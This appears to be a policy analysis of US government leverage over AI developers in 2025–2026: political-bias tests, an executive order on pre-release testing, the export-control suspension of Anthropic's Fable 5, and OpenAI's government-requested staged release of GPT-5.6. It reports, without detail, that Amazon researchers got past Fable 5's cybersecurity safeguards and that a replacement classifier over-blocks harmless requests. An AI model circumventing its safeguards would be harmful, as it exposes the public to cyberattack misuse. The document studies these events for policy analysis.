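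In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to supply federal agencies with their chatbots for a nominal $1. Immediate revenue can't have been much of a motive, although both companies may have hoped for larger contracts later or for the government's goodwill.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

Within four months of the order, two leading developers published tests of political bias in their models. OpenAI published the first, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025), on 9 October 2025. Its researchers wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version calls migration an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use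 its military.

Another copy of an OpenAI model then graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

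OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic followed on 13 November with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025). Its researchers used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for the same kind of help, written from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an argument in favor of Democratic healthcare policy and one for an argument in favor of Republican healthcare policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

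The scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5, and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic also counted how often models acknowledged opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did in 46% of answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which might have favoured Anthropic's models. But GPT-5 agreed with its judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time on a sample, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The set-up is a bigger concern, because Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts.

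GPT-5 was OpenAI's least biased model on OpenAI's test but ranked fifth of six models on Anthropic's. The companies were measuring somewhat different things, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". If an agency asks for evidence of neutrality, the result will therefore depend on which test is used.

### Most of the work began before the order

The dates suggest a connection to the order, and journalists drew one. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's publication in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentioned the order when covering OpenAI's test. Neither company mentioned the order in its own account. Both also published before Vought's guidance, when, as Axios noted, it was unclear how a company could comply.

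Anthropic had been working on political bias for much longer. It says it has trained its models since early 2024 to show traits such as discussing politics without taking strong partisan positions, and has reported tests for political bias for each model since February 2025. OpenAI said its evaluation came from a "months-long effort" that built on a July update.

The models' release dates are also evidence that the order was not the cause. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 15 days after the signing, so it must have done most of the training before then. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest on Anthropic's test, in March.

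The companies' silence proves little, since a developer with customers of every political view has good reason not to credit a president for its product decisions. The order may well have influenced what the companies published and when, though that is a much smaller effect than changing the models. Anthropic automated a manual test, compared itself with competitors and released the method. These steps would help a company that expected federal buyers to ask about neutrality.

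Outside researchers could provide better evidence by putting the same questions to models from before and after July 2025. Hall and his co-authors instead studied how users perceive the models. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular ones, and more of them trusted the neutral versions. That gives developers a commercial motive to reduce bias, so even a clear improvement after July 2025 would not by itself show that the order caused it.

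Officials may in turn have borrowed a method that developers already used, much as California's legislators did with safety frameworks. Four weeks after Anthropic described its paired requests, Vought's guidance gave "prompt pairs" on political topics as an example of a bias test. Vought did not say where the example came from. The Energy Department then put such tests into its mandatory clause.

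### The buyer's right and the seller's guess

Leaving aside free-speech limits on official pressure, the case for the order is that a customer may decide what to buy. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public has good reason to want one that is truthful and nonpartisan, and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers. Trump also told officials to avoid being too prescriptive and to let companies take different approaches.

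The main objection to the order is that it is vague. Brookings asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC and three other organisations urged GSA to remove the principles from its draft as "ill-defined" (EPIC, 2026). The order adds to the problem by listing "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. If a federal employee asked for a summary of research on discrimination in hiring, a truthful answer might have to discuss both concepts. A nervous developer might train its model to avoid them, weakening truth-seeking in order to look neutral.

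A company that could lose a contract for breaking an unclear rule has reason to be more cautious than the rule requires. Secret government tests would make it harder to know what the rule allows. GSA's March draft also required contractors to follow, as far as possible, OMB directives issued later in the contract. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, warned that such open-ended duties and vague definitions made the proposal legally risky for sellers. In January, the Pentagon had made "model objectivity" a primary standard for its purchases without defining it, according to the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”*.

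The published evidence so far does not show developers adopting the administration's opinions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests both penalise slant in either direction. Companies also openly opposed the vague wording, and GSA removed much of it, so on this point their influence on the government is more visible than its influence on them. Over-compliance would be easier to miss on narrow subjects that neither test covers.

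Scoring well on neutrality may not protect a company. Within months of Anthropic's publication, Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" during a contract dispute with the Defense Department, as NOTUS recounts in *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*. The dispute was about permitted uses, not biased answers. In the earlier inequality, p1 was therefore not close to zero, because a company could do what the order asked and still suffer for another reason.

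### Strict terms for sellers and little hold on anyone else

The order meets the test of refusal better than any of the voluntary pledges. A developer that rejects an agency's terms loses the sale, though one with no interest in federal customers loses nothing by refusing. A developer that accepts the terms and then breaks them can lose payment or the contract, but by then the contract has turned the informal expectation into a legal duty.

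Agencies also have stronger means of checking compliance than the White House had in 2023. The Energy Department can demand yearly confirmation that a system still complies. GSA's final clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, and it lets the government run its own tests. How useful these powers are depends on whether agencies use them and whether their tests measure bias any better than the companies' tests do.

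The order changed contracts and the documents that sellers must provide. The evidence that it changed the models is weak, because the most relevant work was already under way and developers had commercial reasons to continue it.

The guidance covers any seller of language models to federal agencies, including companies that never signed a pledge. It exempts national security systems and does not require agencies to apply it to free open-source models. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. A later president could revoke the order sooner, but clauses already in contracts would remain until an agency changed them or the contracts ended.

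## The June 2026 order on frontier models and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a separate legal power to restrict two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers worldwide. Developers deciding whether to participate under the voluntary order now also had to consider the mandatory restriction.

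### What the order asks of developers

Most of the order is about defending computer networks. Section 3 covers new models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a test and a procedure.

The test for a covered frontier model is a classified benchmark of its "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to qualify. Under Biden's 2023 order, a developer could tell from its own training records whether it had crossed the reporting threshold. It can't do that with a classified benchmark, so it has to ask the government, and agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

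Under the procedure as printed in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, who receive it before the public does. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* instead places the 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public gets it. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then spent two weeks patching their systems, the public would wait 44 days.

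The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) covers only section 3. Under section 5, a standard provision in executive orders, nothing in the order impairs the legal authority of any department or agency. The Commerce Department therefore kept whatever power over exports Congress had given it. Trump had promised not to use this order to create a licensing system, but that promise did not rule out officials stopping a release by other means.

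### How 90 days became 30

The process that led to the order began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company released it only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House considered an order after the announcement.

Early on, officials discussed something close to a licence. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said they were studying a process in which developers would release future models after these had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). That comparison suggests a power to block releases, since the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market.

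Two weeks later, the plan was voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May, in which section 3(c) has the same wording as in the final order. The draft gave the government access for up to 90 days. Technology companies had pushed to cut this to 14 days, according to Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026).

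Trump called off the signing that day, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March, had reportedly phoned him that morning to object.

Accounts conflict over who else intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Politico explained the decision differently, reporting that leading chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. The industry was not united, since OpenAI supported the order, according to a source who spoke to Semafor.

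Twelve days later Trump signed almost the same text. The only change in section 3 that matters much to a developer is the cut from 90 days to 30. WIRED's sources credit senior aides with reviving the order, including chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. They also mention executives at several of the largest AI firms, who told officials that models were improving too quickly to put the order off forever. Trump approved it once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. If companies had asked for 14 days, they got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut, or 79%.

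AI developers also influenced the order less visibly, through their existing practices. Sacks complained in May that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. The staged release in section 3 closely resembles what Anthropic did in April, when it let defenders use Mythos first. Like the pledges of 2023 and 2024, the order calls for something that at least one leading company was already doing. It would be a greater burden on a rival that had planned to sell its next model to everyone on the first day.

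### Three days on the market

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon warns officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw the models, then restrict them by letter; Anthropic shuts both down worldwide |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
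| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, which is why Anthropic was willing to sell it to the public.

The US government had seen Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions weeks of work with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute to attack the model's safeguards before launch. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told officials several times when it planned to release the model, and they did not object. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw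 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), he also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

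Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not describe. The pressure was still informal. Anthropic left the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

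Lutnick's letter barred access only for foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign staff. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### Why the letter was binding

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it let any foreign national use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". None of the pledges, declarations or requests in the earlier cases included a similar threat.

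The document was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs, and that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act's provision on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation that applies when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He did not rely on the executive order, so section 3(c) did not prevent him from acting.

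It is unclear whether he used those powers correctly. A customer abroad who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. The department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The military intelligence regulation also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing novel and uncertain.

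An American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court to cancel the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls a week later.

Even a legally doubtful order of this kind binds a company in practice, because a company that waits for a court to rule before obeying risks prosecution. Steel companies faced the same choice when Truman seized their mills in 1952, and they also complied under protest. Anthropic called the letter a legal directive and obeyed it the same evening, but argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new frontier models.

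### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for releases. He allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

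Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, since Lutnick could name every Mythos 5 user but no Fable 5 users.

His letter of 30 June ended the controls. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

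In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised "expanded early access" to both the model and its safeguards, with its engineers available to help the testers. It also offered to warn officials quickly about serious weaknesses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. The company notes that some of this continued almost two years of earlier cooperation.

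The classifier is unusually good evidence that government pressure changed Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic insisted that the weakness had exposed no dangerous ability that other models lacked. If it believed this, it had little reason to annoy the programmers who use its model with extra refusals. It might have patched the weakness anyway, since developers routinely fix reported flaws, but probably less strictly and on its own schedule. But the change was caused by a binding order, after officials had made an informal request that Friday morning and failed, so it is weak evidence of what informal requests can achieve.

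The promises about future models are harder to classify. Export law governs who may receive a product, and nothing in it obviously allows a Commerce Secretary to demand that a company lend engineers or provide computing power to government testers. Anthropic offered both as voluntary commitments, but it negotiated them while a legal order was keeping its best products off the market.

### A security response or a warning?

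A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", in remarks reproduced by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks, who had fought the executive order, supported the letter. He said that a trusted partner had shown that the safeguards failed badly, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide scope unprecedented but thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, after a fix, which is consistent with a fix having been their aim.

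Anthropic responded by trying to reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report with eight other models, and it succeeded with all eight, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deny foreign spies any capability that Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

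Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide ban. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' conclusions, and officials may have had classified reasons for concern.

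Some of the hostility predated Fable 5. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the export letter went out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported in September that personality differences had "added fuel to the fire" and that the Commerce Secretary now considered Anthropic "back on the right side". If a grudge explains the letter, other developers have more to fear from a quarrel with officials than from a security finding.

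Both sides agree that Anthropic's refusal of an informal request led to the sanction, which may matter more to those developers than the motive for the sanction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The day after the letter, another person told Axios that it had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer defy the White House. An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed permission to release a frontier model.

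An action can be a sincere response to danger and still work as a warning. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Answers to several of them would help show how much of the government's conduct was a response to the danger.

| Evidence | If security drove the decision | If pressure drove it | On the public record |
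|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assessment of Fable 5 | Officials finished one before the letter | They acted first and tested later | An official refers to an evaluation but gives no date |
| Comparison with other models | Fable 5 was clearly more dangerous on the same tests | Rivals did as well and stayed on sale | Anthropic says rivals matched the reported result; an official says none reached Mythos's level |
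| Reason for lifting the controls | A measured improvement in safeguards | Promises on other matters | Both a new safeguard and wider promises |
| Treatment of the next similar weakness | The same for any developer | Depends on relations with the White House | No comparable case made public |

The comparison with other models would be the most informative. Anthropic tested whether rival models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. Officials may have been asking what else an attacker could get out of Mythos, the much more capable underlying model. Each side could be right about its own question. The officials' question is the one that matters for security, and it could be answered by testing how much of Mythos's full ability someone could extract through Fable 5 and comparing the result with the same test for GPT-5.5.

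Making the comparison in the last row will take patience and some luck, because "is informed" letters are private. The public learned of this letter because the company announced it and reporters obtained copies. If another developer received one and quietly complied, outsiders might never be able to make the comparison.

The alarm seems real from the public evidence, but the remedy seems excessive. Several companies raised concerns independently of any dispute with the Pentagon, and Amazon stood to lose money by harming Anthropic. But worry about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not explain why Canadians, or Anthropic's own foreign engineers, had to lose access. One official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, a condition that Anthropic could not have met by changing Fable 5's safeguards.

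### A sanction held in reserve

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls as head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, connected the letter to the voluntary order. At a House hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that any company ignoring the order's pathway now knows the bureau can restrict its models with the "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

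That is close to a textbook threat in Wu's sense, with an official, a request and a power the official has just used. Section 3 of the order sets no penalty for not taking part, but Kessler supplied one from a separate statute. Agencies were still writing the framework that companies were supposed to follow.

Kessler told the committee that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick could send the letter within about a day of a complaint, aim it at a single company, and withdraw it in stages as the company cooperated. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead use an existing category for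 newly controlled items to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer would know what triggers a restriction.

Fable 5 was off the market for about 19 days, while a company that accepted the order's full review might wait 30. Waiting could therefore cost more in lost sales than being suspended, even if suspension were certain for anyone who refused, so the threat has to deter developers for some other reason. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so Anthropic could not know that the suspension would end after 19 days. The company had also recently filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of more than $900 billion according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). If the uncertainty lowered that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose more than $9 billion.

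In the earlier inequality, L is therefore very large for a company in Anthropic's position. The problem is p1, the chance that a company is sanctioned even if it complies. Before launch, Anthropic had done much of what the order asks, including giving government testers access and announcing its release date, yet it lost both models three days after releasing them. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, makes the same point, describing a model that the government reviewed, cleared, and then disabled within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. A developer could reasonably conclude that joining the voluntary framework offers little protection and that agreeing when officials call offers a lot. The letter would then do more to make developers comply with improvised requests than with the order.

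Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something similar in May, when Trump cancelled the first signing. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to the next AI cyber threat with whatever it could put together under pressure. Trump signed the order a week later, but the process it called for did not yet exist on 12 June.

The sanction has limits as well. It would lose most of its force if a court accepted that remote access is not an export. It also shut Fable 5 down for Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, so a developer that verified its users' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar letter. Using the power also hurts the government's own interests. The shutdown took a defensive tool away from allies and American security teams, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the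 whole US industry.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statute with a fair and transparent procedure. It objected to the way Lutnick did it. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases eventually. But when a Republican member asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

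## The staged release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

Anthropic refused an informal request on 12 June 2026 and received a binding order the same day. Within two weeks, officials made a request to OpenAI about an unreleased model, and OpenAI agreed.

GPT-5.6 is a series of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which performs about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price; and Luna, the cheapest. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to offer the series only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. No statute or formal order required OpenAI to agree.

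### From an open launch to about 20 customers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited launch on Wednesday 24 June. He also spoke that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to an Axios source. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* repeats a stronger version, in which Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, but doesn't give a source for it.

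In a memo the next day, reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies, which it did not name.

OpenAI described the arrangement more gently in public. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with trusted partners at the government's request and had "shared" their participation with the government. It told Fortune that it supplied names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Sharing a list is much less of a concession than waiting for officials to approve each name on it. Altman's memo is probably the better guide to what happened, since he was explaining to employees why they could not sell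 the product more widely.

A post by Altman on launch day is the best evidence that the request changed a product decision. He called it "bad news" that GPT-5.6 was launching "in limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". No company that signed the White House or Seoul pledges is known to have said anything comparable about a launch. OpenAI confirmed both the request and its effect, whereas in the dispute over British testing the public learned of the American request from unnamed officials.

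OpenAI's launch post also justifies a phased release on safety grounds, saying that tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI had foreseen that it might need to stagger the release, but had not foreseen that the government would approve each customer or that only about 20 would have access at launch. The request therefore made the first release narrower, but without it OpenAI might have either launched to everyone on 26 June or started with a larger group of its own choosing.

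OpenAI's safety framework did not require the delay. Sol found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that it fell short of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Officials used a different standard, intervening because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source who spoke to Axios. OpenAI's own results support the comparison. On one test of the ability to write attacks, Sol was competitive with an early version of Anthropic's Mythos while producing about a third as much text.

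The restriction on Terra is harder to explain, since anyone could already buy a model about as good. OpenAI reported that all three models got better at hacking when they had more time to reason, so officials may have had grounds to include the cheaper ones. But a company choosing its own precautions would probably have held back Sol and sold the other two.

### "Many changes", none of them described

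During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for that Thursday and immediately began widening the preview, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. All three models became generally available on 9 July.

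In an interview that morning, CNBC asked Altman whether OpenAI had made changes or added safeguards as a result of the talks. He answered "Yes, of course" and said the company had made "many changes" along the way. Testers would find something, he said, and OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was a good one to have.

If that is accurate, government testers influenced the product as well as its launch date, and OpenAI could reject some of their suggestions. But Altman gave no details, as Smillie (2026) pointed out in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. We don't know how many changes OpenAI made or how large they were. They could have involved the models' training, the filters around them, or the rules on who may use which features. We also don't know which changes came before 26 June. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about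 a month by then, so some of the changes may have been unrelated to the 13 days of limited access.

OpenAI would have changed some things anyway. When the preview began, it said it would use customers' feedback to reduce unnecessary refusals and delays, and that outside experts would keep attacking the safeguards. Some of the changes may therefore have made the models more permissive. Anthropic's account of its own negotiations is much more informative because it describes the filter Anthropic added and how often that filter blocked the reported technique.

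Altman praised the government's testers as technically impressive. He may well have meant it, but he also expected to bring them his next model.

A before-and-after test would be better evidence than an interview. Someone with access on 26 June could have tried the same attacks then and again on 9 July. Only OpenAI, the government, outside testers and about 20 customers could have done this, and none has published such a comparison.

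### Thirteen days of delay against eighteen days of controls

OpenAI's limited release lasted 13 days. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18, from 12 to 30 June.

| | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials asked | Before launch | Three days after launch |
| The company's answer | It agreed | It left the models running |
| What followed | No legal order | Export controls, with a threat of criminal and civil penalties |
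| Duration | 13 days of limited access | 18 days of controls |
| Who had access | About 20 companies at first | No customers for two weeks, then approved organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| End date | "Couple of weeks", in Altman's estimate | None given |

For a few days OpenAI, which had agreed, was hardly better off than Anthropic, which had refused. On 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview began, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) noted. Both companies could then offer their most capable new models only to customers acceptable to the government. Anthropic's Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, eight days before the public release of GPT-5.6.

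Under the inequality from the discussion of threats, complying makes sense if the loss from complying is smaller than the loss from the sanction multiplied by how much complying lowers the chance of that sanction. Suppose a company counts only days off the market and values them all equally. It would accept a 13-day delay to avoid an 18-day suspension only if it believed that complying made the suspension at least 72 percentage points less likely. That is a demanding condition, and a company that doubted officials would act twice in a month might have refused.

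However, OpenAI had to decide before anyone knew that the controls would last 18 days. On 26 June, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks with no clear end date. If OpenAI feared a 60-day suspension, complying would have been worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of one by only about 22 percentage points.

Each day also cost Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Anthropic had to switch off products that customers were already using, while OpenAI postponed products that hardly anyone had yet and could go on selling GPT-5.5. A suspension might also have alarmed investors when OpenAI was exploring a stock market listing, according to an Associated Press report in WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Complying therefore looks like a reasonable choice, even though the two periods differed in length by only five days.

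This account of OpenAI's reasoning is an inference. The company's stated reason was that a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests it thought refusing the government's request would delay the public launch for longer, but it did not say why it would, and it did not mention Anthropic.

OpenAI was also cooperating before the Fable 5 suspension took Anthropic's models offline. In the week President Trump signed the June order, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said the company would let the government test its most powerful models before release, according to Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. Fear of a similar suspension therefore cannot explain that decision.

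In the same week, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal testing of the most capable models but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Three weeks later, it went against that position by letting officials decide who could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI probably would have accepted the tests without any threat, so if the Fable 5 suspension influenced the company, it most likely influenced the decision to limit customers.

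OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it. The company wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, companies, defenders against cyberattacks and foreign partners. OpenAI may have objected to keep a one-off concession from becoming the normal procedure.

In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) for "a consistent and repeatable approach" to testing. So OpenAI objected mainly to the improvised process and the limits on access, and much less to government testing.

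### Licensing by request?

Critics on the left and right reached the same conclusion within weeks. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme for frontier models is "voluntary" in name only. On the day GPT-5.6 launched, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in its post *What Should Be Done* (2026) and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

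Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Ball left a fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation to build a policy team at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he should not count as another independent voice. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected that officials were choosing which companies got the model with "No law. No process. No oversight."

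When Axios reported that OpenAI had a green light for its public launch, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing and meetings were voluntary and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

Conner claims that the administration controls the standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. The evidence on early access is strong. Altman's memo describes officials approving customers one at a time, which goes further than the June order, which lets a developer help choose the trusted partners who receive a model early.

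There is less evidence that officials controlled the date. OpenAI did wait until they were satisfied, but Altman had predicted a delay of a couple of weeks. Axios also reported on the day of the initial launch that the government supported OpenAI's plan for a broad release unless the extra testing raised concerns. The public launch came 13 days later, so officials may have had a chance to object without setting the timetable. That would still be a form of control, though a weaker one than requiring a company to obtain a licence first.

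Conner's weakest claim is that the president determines what models must achieve. The Foundation for American Innovation says the administration had no standard at all, which was closer to the truth in June because agencies had not yet finished the framework that the order called for. CAISI's testers may have had their own working criteria, but OpenAI could not have read them in advance and designed GPT-5.6 to meet them.

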